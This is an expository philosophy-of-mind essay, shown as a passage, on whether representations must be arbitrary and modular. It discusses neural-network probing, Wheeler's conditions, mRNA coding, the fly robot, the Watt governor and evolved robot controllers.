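# Must cognitive representation be internal and modular? Arbitrariness, homuncularity and the reading of neural networks

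## What it means for an inner state to represent something

A representation, in philosophy and cognitive science, is a state that stands for something in a system's activity and can be right or wrong about it. A driver's belief that the road ahead is clear is one example. Most neuroscientists would say that the activity in a rat's brain that tracks its location in a maze is another. According to Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), no other idea has been as central to the sciences of the mind since the 1950s, when behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without inner states, collapsed. Engineers now use the same word for states inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. A researcher can record the numbers inside a language model while it processes a sentence and use them to predict, usually correctly, whether a given word is a noun or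 a verb. This raises the question of whether the network represents the word as a noun.

Machine-learning engineers often call any intermediate state of a network a "representation", as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In this usage, every state between input and output trivially represents something, so the word explains nothing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's 2017 complaint that the representational theory of mind was "slowly becoming the 'causally relevant to the processing theory of mind'".

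Researchers usually mean more than that by the word, though. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it is meant to explain the mistake, and it can do so only if some state in the network has the function of tracking parts of speech and got this word wrong.

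### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small calculations, each done by a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as turning any negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A layer's activations for a given input to the network, listed in order, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

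The weights stay fixed while the network runs, and the activations change with every input. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and then repeats the process. Engineers can therefore print out every number in the finished network without knowing what any of them contributes. The field of interpretability tries to determine what these numbers contribute.

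Most current language models are transformers. They handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their basic task is to predict the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design. The model first turns each token into a vector, then processes these vectors in a series of blocks. Every block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which is made up of ordinary units of the kind just described and works on each position separately. A last step converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

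Transformers are distinctive in how their layers communicate. Each layer reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions in it instead.

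One of researchers' two basic tools is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a property of the input or the world from a network's activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) lays out the standard procedure, in which the researcher fits the probe on one set of activations with known labels and scores it on a separate set. The main case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes can predict from its activations which squares are occupied and by which player.

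An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see what changes downstream. A researcher can delete part of an activation vector (ablation), swap in activations from another input (patching), or shift the vector along a chosen direction (steering). An intervention can show that the activations affect what the network does, whereas a probe can only show a correlation.

### Vehicle and content

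The position of the needle on a car's fuel gauge can represent that the tank is half full. Philosophers call the physical state that does the representing (here, the needle's position) the vehicle, and what it represents (that the tank is half full) its content.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, uses an adding machine to illustrate the difference between vehicle and content. The machine goes into one physical state and then another, and together these cause it to go into a third. Suppose there is a mapping from the machine's states to numbers such that whenever the first two states map to n and m, the third maps to n + m. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. The causal relations hold among the vehicles, and the mapping to numbers explains why the sequence counts as addition. Egan adds that, with enough ingenuity, one can map the states of almost anything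 to almost anything else. Most philosophers therefore want a stronger relation between vehicle and content than the mere existence of a mapping.

In a neural network, the natural candidate for a vehicle is the pattern of activations, as Harding suggests. The later layers respond to this pattern, which is their only source of information about whether the word is a noun. Interpretability researchers use the term "feature" ambiguously. It mostly means a direction or pattern in activations that they treat as one unit of meaning, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, show that they also use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity matters because it confuses what a network represents with which part of the network represents it, and evidence about one may not settle the other.

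### Why correlation is not enough

A fuel gauge's needle represents only the fuel level, although its position also correlates with the current in the gauge's wiring and the distance driven since the last fill-up.

The usual measure of correlation in this literature is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If smoke makes fire less surprising, the two share information. Yetman requires some mutual information between a state and the object it represents, but adds other conditions. These are needed because mutual information is symmetric. Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but nobody thinks the petrol in a tank represents the fuel gauge's needle. Mutual information is also nearly everywhere. Yetman's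 map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink supply.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that, on the purely informational notion of representation, a person's heart rate represents their anxiety and green leaves represent past sunlight. They think the notion is useful because it lets computer scientists study the mathematics of activations without first settling a philosophical dispute. But they consider it too permissive for anyone who wants to know what special role representations play in a brain or a network.

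For language models there is an even starker version of the problem. The activations come from the sentence by a fixed computation, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality says that such a computation cannot add information about anything:

I(activations; part of speech) ≤ I(sentence; part of speech)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a very mild assumption, a sentence carries as much information about which of its words are nouns and verbs as BERT's internal states do. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, we would not need to look inside the network.

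The network can change the format of the information. Baker and colleagues use the retina as a comparison. Its signals already contain the information that a cat is in view, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system put it in a form that a simple decoder can use. This is the best argument for probes, because a simple probe's success shows that the information is in a form the next layer could plausibly use. It doesn't show that the next layer does use it.

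### Being wrong

Tree rings correlate well with a tree's age, but a tree occasionally grows two rings in one year. If someone counts the rings and gets the age wrong, the mistake is the counter's. When a fuel gauge jams at half while the tank runs dry, the gauge itself is wrong. Egan counts only things that can be wrong in this way as representations in the full sense, which excludes tree rings and smoke. She quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

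Misrepresentation matters here because correlation alone can't account for it. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, explains the problem using Dretske's definition, on which a state v carries the information that i only if the probability of i given v is exactly 1. Suppose cows set off an inner state in an animal, and horses sometimes set it off too. Then the state carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present. If other animals also set it off, the content expands to include them, so the state is never mistaken.

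Baker and colleagues find the same problem in neuroscience. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain region responds to outlets just as it does to faces. If its activity represents whatever it correlates with, then it represents "face or outlet" and is always right. To call the response to an outlet an error, a scientist has to assume something more, such as that the region helps the person recognise other people.

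Dretske appealed to learning. Suppose an inner state once led the animal to fetch a milking stool when a cow was there, and this success strengthened the link between the state and the fetching. On his view, the state now has the function of indicating cows, because its connection to cows explains why it came to control that behaviour. A later activation by a horse therefore counts as an error. The proposal seems well suited to neural networks, whose weights result from past success at a task, and Harding thinks a trained network's task is easier to state than an animal's. But language models commonly go through several stages of training with different aims, and it isn't obvious which stage should determine a state's function.

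### What job does the state do?

Ramsey separates the question of how a physical structure comes to function as a representation at all from the question of how something already presumed to be a representation gets its particular content. He thinks philosophers have spent most of their effort on content. A theory may say what a state is about and when the state misrepresents, yet still omit what he considers the main thing, which is how the state functions as a representation. His "job description challenge" requires any theory that posits representations to explain how they serve as representations in the system.

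*Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) illustrates this demand with a kidney. If a physiologist claimed that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then described the tubes and hormones involved, one could accept the whole description and still ask where the representations were. To answer, the physiologist would have to point to something that is about something else, that can misrepresent it, and whose content matters to what it causes. The explanation would also have to be mechanical. The fuel gauge is no longer a good guide here, because it does its job only when a driver looks at it. A brain or network has no driver inside it, and positing one would only raise the same question about the driver's own inner states.

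Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which a state represents something because it responds reliably to that thing and goes on to affect other states. He thinks such a state is a relay. In a doorbell, the current in the wire tracks the button perfectly and causes the ringing, but a full account of why the bell rings needs only the button, the current and the bell. Adding that the current represents a visitor explains nothing more. Ramsey does accept the symbols in older, classical computer models of the mind as representations, because the system builds an inner model of something and the symbols stand in for its parts. Connectionist models, the ancestors of today's networks, mostly fail his test. He recalls that when he asked researchers in San Diego in the 1980s how the inner nodes of their networks functioned as representations, they often shrugged and replied, "what else could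 they be doing?"

Ramsey's verdict on networks is much less secure than his demand. Morgan argues that, once both notions are properly defined, anything that counts as an inner model in Ramsey's sense also counts as a receptor, and vice versa, and that even plants have them. He also notes that much connectionist research treats a trained network as embodying the structure of its task, which would make it a model by Ramsey's own standard. Rupert objects that Ramsey keeps asking whom the information "tells" something, although Dretske defined information mathematically, without requiring a listener. Rupert would judge that definition by whether it helps explain intelligent behaviour.

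None of this justifies inferring a representation from a successful probe alone. Ramsey's receptor at least affects the rest of the system, whereas a probe doesn't establish that the state affects anything. The demand for a job description has also continued after the debate over connectionism, and Ward (2026) still starts from Ramsey's two questions.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation. Michael Wheeler argues that a state represents only if it is an arbitrary code, picked out by the information it carries, and works inside a system of cooperating modules. Defenders of situated action reply that a system closely coupled to its surroundings can often manage without representations. Others accept representations but deny that separate parts must carry them. While the dispute continues, interpretability researchers have working tests of whether a network's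 activations carry information about something, whether the network uses that information, and whether the activations can misrepresent it.

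## The argument that representations need arbitrary codes and cooperating modules

Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, arrived at his two conditions while defending inner representations against research that seemed to make them unnecessary. Cognitive scientists had mostly looked for the causes of intelligent behaviour inside the brain, but by the 1990s, work in robotics, neuroscience and psychology suggested that the body and its surroundings often contribute much to such behaviour. Clark (1998), in *Where Brain, Body, and World Collide*, complained that theorists had paid too much attention to the "inner neural machine" and too little to everything around it. Wheeler and Clark (1999), in *Genic Representation*, asked whether neural states still deserve a special description if so much else contributes to what an animal does.

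They looked for an answer in genetics. Biologists say that genes code for traits, although they know that a gene does nothing without a cell and the cell's environment. If something justifies this way of talking about genes, it might also justify talking about representations in the brain.

### Causes outside the brain

Wheeler and Clark speak of causal spread when something turns out to depend on causes outside the system that people had thought responsible for it. Many cases are harmless. Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, gives the example of a C program, which is nearly useless without a working operating system, though nobody concludes from this that the program contains no instructions.

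Causal spread is non-trivial when outside causes explain a distinctive feature of the thing being explained. Mississippi alligators lay their eggs in nests of rotting vegetation, where cooler eggs produce females and warmer eggs produce males, so any explanation of why a hatchling is male has to mention the temperature of the nest. There are similar cases in behaviour. Babies who can't yet crawl make more stepping movements when held in the air than when their feet are on a hard surface. This fits the idea that young infants stop stepping because their legs have become too heavy. If that is right, the change comes from the legs and not from the brain's instructions.

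Whether this threatens representations depends on how much we expect a representation to do by itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela objected to the idea that DNA contains the information that specifies a living being. They thought it confused "essential participation with unique responsibility", since the whole network of interactions in a cell makes the cell what it is. Wheeler agrees that DNA isn't solely responsible. But the objection only works against what he and Clark call strong instructionism, the view that a code must fully specify its outcome. Someone who knew such a code could in principle predict the outcome in every relevant detail. Ordinary programs would fail that test too, so Wheeler drops the requirement. He keeps the underlying idea that there is a real difference between a representation and the background it works against, and so has to say what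 that difference is.

### Keeping gravity out

A weaker proposal, that a state represents an outcome if the two vary together systematically, counts far too many things as representations. If we could keep an animal's genes constant and vary its environment, its traits would vary too, so the temperature of the nest would code for an alligator's sex. Wheeler borrows another example from the philosopher Matteo Mameli. Human legs have their usual shape partly because every generation grows up under roughly the same gravity, so gravity would code for the shape of legs. The same problem arises with behaviour. If an experimenter could keep a runner's brain activity the same and change the springiness of her legs, her stride would change, so the springiness would represent the stride. Gravity and springiness would count as representations because they correlate with their effects, whereas heart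 rates and green leaves counted because they correlate with their causes.

Wheeler thinks that being selected for an effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for coding for it, although requiring selection would rule out gravity, which natural selection never favoured for what it does to legs. It isn't necessary because a gene for blue eyes could spread only because it sits next to a gene for a useful thick coat, and we would still say that it codes for blue eyes. Mameli's imaginary butterflies show that selection isn't sufficient. They are genetically identical, and they lay their eggs on whatever species of plant they hatched on. One female accidentally lays hers on a new plant, which makes her offspring bigger and fitter, and her descendants take over. Selection has favoured a plant, but it would be odd to say that the plant codes for size. The argument about blue eyes is less secure,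 since Wheeler ends up denying that genes code for anything, including eye colour. He could probably restate it in terms of the protein that the gene helps to make.

In *Minimal Representing*, a reply to the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, Wheeler (2008) sets a limit on any proposed set of sufficient conditions for representation. He calls this limit the neural assumption. If representations help to explain intelligent action, the conditions shouldn't count anything outside the brain as a representation when doing so would be unreasonable, extravagant or useless for explanation. Wheeler defends the assumption mostly on methodological grounds. Neural states probably do something psychologically distinctive, and we expect the concept of representation to help explain what it is. A concept that also applied to gravity wouldn't help. Wheeler allows exceptions, such as road signs and some linguistic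 structures, but he expects them to be rare, which other philosophers dispute.

The neural assumption can count against a theory that treats gravity as representational, but only if we have already judged that including gravity is unreasonable. That judgment is easy for gravity and much harder for a notebook that somebody relies on instead of memory. A trained neural network has no brain to serve as the default location of representations, so anyone who applied the assumption to one would need a new list of things that obviously don't represent, perhaps starting with the processor's temperature.

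### Arbitrariness

Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, accepts that a neural system counts as representational only if it is the source of at least some of the behaviour's richness and flexibility. The system must also have two architectural traits, the first of which is arbitrariness.

Wheeler explains arbitrariness with the example of a book that he might use to prop open his office door. Many other objects would do, provided they are heavy enough and don't block the doorway. These objects have physical properties in common, and there is no reason to say that any of them represents anything. Wheeler picks a suitable book from the shelf because of the state of his brain. Other neural states could have done this job too, but they would have in common the ability to carry the relevant information, for instance that the book is heavy enough to hold the door.

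In Wheeler's sense, a system is arbitrary if the different elements that could perform a given function in it qualify because they can carry specific information "when organized and exploited in the right way", and not because of non-informational physical properties such as shape or weight. Each element must still have some physical property that lets it carry the information, but the condition concerns what all the possible substitutes have in common.

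A sign can be arbitrary in Wheeler's sense even if it resembles what it stands for. "Meow" sounds like the noise it names, but Wheeler argues that French and English speakers pronounce the word differently, and that the various sounds count as the same word because of what they mean. He does not require the class to be infinite or even large, or representations to combine as words do in sentences. He thinks the ability to combine affects how powerful a system of representations is, not whether it is one.

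### Modules in place of little people

Wheeler's second condition, homuncularity, is named after the homunculus, a little man inside the head who reads the brain's representations as a driver reads a fuel gauge. The little man would then need explaining himself. Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are harmless if each is less clever than the whole person. To explain how a machine plays chess, one can posit a part that lists the legal moves, another that scores them and a third that picks the highest score. Picking the highest score takes only repeated comparisons of two numbers, which a few switches can do without any intelligence. William Lycan developed the idea into a general theory of mind, in which each level of a person's organisation consists of simpler parts working together.

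Wheeler calls a system homuncular when one can divide it into hierarchically organised modules that communicate with each other, and each module performs a well-defined subtask that contributes to the overall solution. A module must be a part that one can reliably re-identify and that has its own causal role. The version in *Traits, Genes, and Coding* doesn't mention hierarchy explicitly, but Wheeler adds in a note that one could in principle divide any complex subtask further, until the analysis "bottoms out" in primitive biochemical functions.

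Ordinary neural networks seemed to Wheeler to meet the homuncularity condition. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (1994), he suggested that one could treat a standard network as a single homunculus with a defined job, or treat its layers as modules that pass representations to one another. He was discussing networks in which activity settles into a stable state, and he thought biological brains behave very differently. The 1994 paper also makes homuncularity depend partly on what an outside observer can "usefully" interpret, and the 2007 definition keeps the word "usefully". Two researchers might therefore agree about every cause and effect in a system but disagree about whether a division of it is useful.

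A useful division also might not exist. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen used a simple genetic algorithm, a program that evolves solutions by variation and selection, to show that evolution can produce designs that don't break down into simpler subtasks. An engineer usually starts from the subtasks, but evolution selects designs only by how well they work as a whole. Competent behaviour alone is therefore not evidence of homuncularity. This result doesn't refute Wheeler, who would say that such a design has no representations.

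### Why each condition needs the other

The definition of arbitrariness refers to elements that a system exploits "in the right way", and homuncularity specifies what that way is. One module produces an element and another consumes it. Wheeler argues that we can understand what the second module does only if we treat the element as carrying information. If the second module responded to the element's weight, for example, we could explain what it does by the weight alone.

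A division of labour isn't enough for representation. A car's fuel pump and its cylinders have separate jobs, and the cylinders consume what the pump supplies. But the cylinders use petrol because it burns, and only liquids that burn in a similar way could replace it, so we don't need to describe what passes between the two parts as information.

Wheeler borrows the opposite case from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Some plants start to flower when the days get longer. Another change in the environment could have triggered flowering just as well, so the lengthening day looks arbitrary in Wheeler's sense, but nobody wants to say that it represents an instruction to flower. Wheeler answers that the plant might count as a consumer, but there is no producer, because nothing encoded the instruction in the length of the day.

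This reply deals with the plant but weakens another part of Wheeler's argument. He uses the doorstop example to argue that representation requires arbitrariness, and infers that it also requires homuncularity because the two occur together. But if the lengthening day is arbitrary without a producer, arbitrariness can occur without homuncularity. Wheeler could say instead that the day isn't arbitrary, since no system exploits it in the right way. But then the definition of arbitrariness already includes homuncularity, and the doorstop example doesn't show that representation requires everything in that definition. The claim that homuncularity is necessary would have to rest on the separate reasons in his 1995 work, to which he refers.

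His third condition is that the vehicles vary systematically with the structures they help to bring about. He considers each condition necessary for representation, and the three together sufficient.

### Two thermostats

The simplest thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal shrinks more than the other as it cools, so the strip bends. In a basic electric heater, the strip is part of the power circuit. When the room gets cold enough, the strip touches a contact and current flows through the heating element. The strip's curvature varies with the room temperature and with what the heater does next, so it has the right correlations for a representation.

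The strip does poorly on arbitrariness because any replacement would have to meet physical requirements, like the weight of the doorstop. It would have to move far enough as it cooled, press hard enough on the contact and conduct electricity. No part of this heater produces a signal for another part to interpret. The bending closes the circuit, and the current warms the element because of the energy it delivers. It is therefore too generous to describe the strip's job as informing the heater that the room is cold. That description would make the strip's possible replacements seem to share a capacity to carry information.

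A digital controller, by contrast, has a sensor circuit that measures the temperature and stores it as a number in memory, say 18. One routine compares the number with a target of 20 and turns the heater on. Another shows 18 on a display, and a third uses the readings from the past few mornings to work out when to start heating the next day. The memory could hold the number as electric charge or as magnetised spots, and in Celsius or Fahrenheit, as long as the sensor circuit and the routines use the same code. These alternatives share the ability to carry the temperature to the routines. The controller also divides into modules with separate jobs. The comparison routine, for instance, subtracts one number from the other and checks whether the result is negative, and simple logic gates can do both.

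The stored number can also be wrong. If sunlight falls on the sensor and the memory holds 25 while the room is cold, the heater stays off, the display shows 25 and the next morning's schedule is wrong. A single false reading explains all three faults. Sunlight on the metal strip would also leave the room cold, but the strip's warmth is enough to explain that. Wheeler thinks a part's present role in the system is enough to make sense of error, whatever its history. The sensor circuit's role is to supply the other routines with the room's temperature, and here it failed. On Dretske's account, by contrast, a state gets its function from past learning. If Wheeler is right, we don't have to decide which stage of a language model's training gave a state its function.

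The comparison also suggests a possible weakness in Wheeler's conditions. Suppose the strip switches a weak radio signal to a furnace in the basement instead of switching the heater's own power. There is now a producer and a consumer, and many other signals would have worked just as well. The signal seems to meet all of Wheeler's conditions, and so would the signal in a wireless doorbell, which Ramsey would call a mere relay. Wheeler could accept that these signals represent in a minimal way, or he could require a richer hierarchy of modules, though his definitions don't specify how rich it must be.

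### Messenger RNA codes and DNA does not

Wheeler's most detailed example is how cells make proteins. The cell uses a stretch of DNA as a template for making RNA. If the cell has a nucleus, as animal and plant cells do, it then cuts out the pieces of RNA that play no part in making the protein, a process called splicing. The result is messenger RNA (mRNA), which passes through a structure called a ribosome three chemical units at a time. Each group of three, or codon, binds a matching molecule of transfer RNA that carries an amino acid, and the ribosome adds that amino acid to the growing protein.

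Biologists know of no convincing chemical reason why a given codon specifies one amino acid rather than another. Wheeler counts the mapping as arbitrary, because a codon does its job by carrying information about which amino acid comes next. The process also has a producer, the machinery that copies and splices the RNA and so encodes the information, and a consumer, the ribosomes and transfer RNA that decode it.

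DNA doesn't qualify, because nothing encodes information in it. Cells copy their DNA, but Wheeler says that copying isn't encoding. Natural selection can't be the producer either, since genes can spread without selection favouring them. He concludes that mRNA codes for proteins but genes don't code for anything.

This is a surprising result for a theory meant to explain why genes are special, and Wheeler considers several ways to avoid it. Godfrey-Smith suggests that once we have interpreted the mRNA, we can extend the interpretation back to the DNA it came from. Wheeler compares DNA to the pattern of light on someone's retina. The pattern helps determine what she does next, but so do her goals, which only come in later, so we wouldn't say that the pattern codes for her action. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought that the step from DNA to mRNA merely converts a message from one medium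 to another, like putting a sentence into Morse code. Wheeler answers that the step does more than this, because cells often splice the same RNA in different ways to make different proteins, and sometimes add or replace individual units.

That is a good answer for animals and plants. In bacteria, the first RNA copy is already the mRNA, and the process looks much more like conversion. Wheeler extends his conclusion to bacteria anyway, because he sees little reason to speak loosely about them when doing so is misleading about other organisms. Someone who thought that DNA does code in bacteria would not have to agree.

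The producer requirement rules out DNA as a representation, and it would also affect which parts of a neural network count as representations. Earlier layers produce a layer's activations and later layers use them, much as mRNA is produced and used. The weights are more like DNA, because they make a large difference to every output but no part of the running network produces them. On Wheeler's view, showing that the weights represent anything would take a further argument.

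Wheeler is also cautious about how much mRNA codes for. Godfrey-Smith argues that a message's content doesn't include all its effects, and that genes can code only for proteins. He gives the example of someone who orders an extra-large pizza knowing that this will make the delivery late, but who hasn't ordered a late delivery. Wheeler thinks there might be a principled way to include some effects further downstream, but he doesn't find one, and his default view is that mRNA codes only for proteins.

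### The fly robot

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, turns to a case that is closer to a brain than proteins are, a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues described in 1992. The robot has to reach a light while avoiding obstacles, which it does in a series of short movements. Its main visual system, partly modelled on the compound eye of a fly, contains a layer of detectors that respond only to motion, so the robot sees nothing when it is still. As it moves, the detectors use the relative motion of things in view to build a temporary map of obstacles, the snap map. A second temporary map, the motor map, combines the directions of the obstacles with the direction of the light, which comes from a separate visual system. The robot uses the motor map to set its next heading as close to the light as it can go without hitting anything.

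The modules are easy to identify. The motion detectors produce the snap map, another part of the system combines it with the information about the light to produce the motor map, and a third part turns the motor map into movement. Wheeler doesn't apply the arbitrariness condition to the robot in this paper, but a different pattern of signals could presumably have served as the snap map if the next module could have used it to locate the obstacles. The snap map could also be wrong, because it locates obstacles by points of contrast and might register a harmless patch of contrast as a barrier.

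Wheeler's view of the robot changed. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* he presented it as an example of behaviour-based robotics, and wrote that the principles of homuncularity do not apply to that style of design. That paper divides the robot into one layer for pursuing the goal and another for avoiding obstacles, whereas the later paper follows the information from the detectors to the motors. Both descriptions may be accurate, but deciding whether the robot is homuncular requires choosing between them, which shows how much depends on the word "usefully".

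Unlike the detailed world models of classical artificial intelligence, the robot's maps leave out the shape, orientation and absolute position of objects. An obstacle appears only as a region to steer away from, at a certain angle from the robot. Wheeler calls such states action-oriented representations, adapting a term of Clark's. They serve one behaviour, describe the world relative to the agent, and depend on a context that they leave implicit. The snap map, for example, doesn't encode the fact that the robot is trying to reach a light in a cluttered room, but the mechanism is built for that situation and the map is useful only there.

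Wheeler thinks it is often an advantage for a representation to depend heavily on its context, though one might object that a state can't represent anything unless it means the same thing wherever it occurs. A system that stored only context-free facts would need some way to work out which of them mattered at the moment. Storing another rule could help, but the system would then have to work out whether that rule was relevant, and so on without end. Hubert Dreyfus had used this regress to argue against representations altogether. Wheeler concludes only that a system doesn't have to represent the context.

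He also describes a mechanism that depends on context just as much but has no representations. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. In Barbara Webb's robotic model, the eardrum nearer the song vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Two neurons, one connected to each ear, link the vibration to movement. Their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't set off the right movements and no part of the cricket has to identify the song first.

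Wheeler says this mechanism is "surely" non-representational, but he doesn't test it against his conditions. The best case for his verdict is that the neurons do their job because their activity fades at the right speed, which is a physical property. Someone could reply that the ears produce a signal about the male's direction, which the motor system consumes. Whether the cricket has representations would then depend on how we describe the neurons' function, as it did with the metal strip. The fly robot is a clearer case, since the snap map combines many readings and a separate part of the system uses the result in a further calculation.

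Gallagher, in *Are minimal representations still representations?*, argues that minimal representations play no part in action itself, and that we can explain action better without them. According to Wheeler's reply, Gallagher thinks they lack the properties that would make them representations, including being lasting and identifiable and belonging to a homuncular system. Wheeler answers that some of them do last. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, for example, stores landmarks as patterns in its own sensing and movement. If it keeps detecting something close on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records a wall on the right. It then uses its stored landmarks to plan routes. Wheeler also thinks that a homuncular system doesn't have to stop and think, because its modules can pass information to one another while the robot is moving and reacting.

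Wheeler does accept one of Gallagher's points. In some systems, components continuously change each other's contributions, which Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation. The more a system works like this, the harder it is to find parts with stable functions, and Wheeler agrees that a system without such parts has no representations. In *Friends Reunited?* (2005), he considers continuous reciprocal causation a much more serious threat than non-trivial causal spread.

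## The argument that situated systems can act without representations

In the early 1990s, some philosophers and roboticists argued that much intelligent behaviour is situated, meaning that it depends on constant interaction with the surroundings, and that inner representations do little to explain it. They wanted to describe the mind with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. Their best-known example was the governor, the part of a steam engine that regulates its speed.

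### The Watt governor

A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, which can drive the machines in a spinning mill. The machines need a constant speed, but the speed drifts whenever the workload or the boiler pressure changes. James Watt's governor corrects the speed by adjusting the throttle valve, which lets steam into the engine. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve again.

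The philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and how far to turn the valve to produce it, turns the valve, and starts again. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) describes this governor as homuncular because its specialised parts pass representations of speed and pressure to one another. Watt's governor has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. Wheeler admitted at the time that his sympathies lay with "the dynamical rebels".

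The movement of the arms follows an equation from ordinary mechanics:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, and n is the gear ratio, so nω is the spindle's speed. The other symbols stand for the strength of gravity (g), the length of the arm (l) and the friction at the hinge (r). In words, the arm's angular acceleration is the outward effect of the spinning, minus the effect of gravity, minus friction. The engine has an equation too, which in simplified form is:

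J (dω/dt) = S(θ) − L

J measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed, S(θ) is the turning force from the steam, and L is the load. The steam's force falls as the arms rise, because the arms set the valve. The arm angle therefore appears in the equation for the engine, just as the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms. Dynamical systems theorists call such systems coupled, because at every moment the state of each determines how the other is changing.

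Van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing it in the angle of its arms. He pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation. He also argued that the two correlate well only when the engine is running steadily, which is when the governor matters least.

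The equation for the arms supports him on this last point. It fixes an arm's acceleration, not its angle. Each speed has its own angle only when the arms have stopped rising or falling, and that angle satisfies cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). For arms 30 centimetres long, it is about 53 degrees when the spindle makes 70 turns a minute and about 62 degrees at 80 turns. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 70 to 80, the arms pass through 58 degrees, the steady angle for 75 turns, while the spindle may still be turning at nearly 80.

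Van Gelder's deepest reason was that angle and speed are "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He thought this relationship was too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does stand for the speed. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about it for a user that relies on the state to deal with that thing. In the governor, the user is the valve. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a position, which a mechanical linkage can use. Bechtel thinks people leave the word "representation" out of their explanations only because the connection is easy to see. He doesn't consider the lag a problem, since representations can be wrong. When the arms pass through 58 degrees in the example above,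 they misrepresent the speed as 75 turns a minute.

Bechtel is right that mutual influence doesn't rule out representation. The number stored in the digital heating controller affects the heater, which changes the temperature that the sensor measures next, but this loop is no reason to deny that the number stands for the temperature. It is less clear that the governor's arms represent anything. The linkage responds to their position and to the force they exert, and a replacement would have to push the valve in much the same way. This makes the arms more like the bending metal strip in a simple thermostat than like a stored number. By Wheeler's later conditions, then, van Gelder may well be right that the governor lacks representations, but the reason would be that the arm angle isn't arbitrary, not that the governor is coupled to the engine.

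### Robots that evolved

In 1993, Wheeler already thought the most compelling reasons for the dynamical approach came from research on robots and other agents that act in the world. One group at the University of Sussex had begun to evolve its robots' controllers instead of designing them. In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) argue that engineers are very good at building complex systems they can divide into almost separate subsystems, but that the design problem becomes intractable when the interactions between parts multiply. Artificial evolution doesn't require anyone to divide up the problem in advance.

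Their robot is a cylinder about 15 centimetres wide that hangs from a frame, and motors move it around much as wheels would. A camera points down at a tilted mirror, which turns to face the way the robot is heading. The control network's only visual inputs are the average brightness of three circular patches of the image, and it also has four touch inputs. One string of artificial genes sets the size and position of the patches, and another sets the network's units and connections, so the robot's eye and its controller evolve together.

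The researchers tested each of a population of 30 controllers on the real robot, which took about an hour and a half per generation. Controllers with better scores were more likely to become parents, and each offspring combined genes from two parents with a few random changes. The first task was to approach a wall covered in white paper. Each controller had four attempts and only the worst one counted, which favoured reliable controllers over lucky ones. Very good controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. The researchers then evolved these controllers further, first to approach a narrower target and then to choose between a white triangle and a white rectangle of the same height and base width. Here, controllers earned points for approaching the triangle and lost points for getting close to the rectangle.

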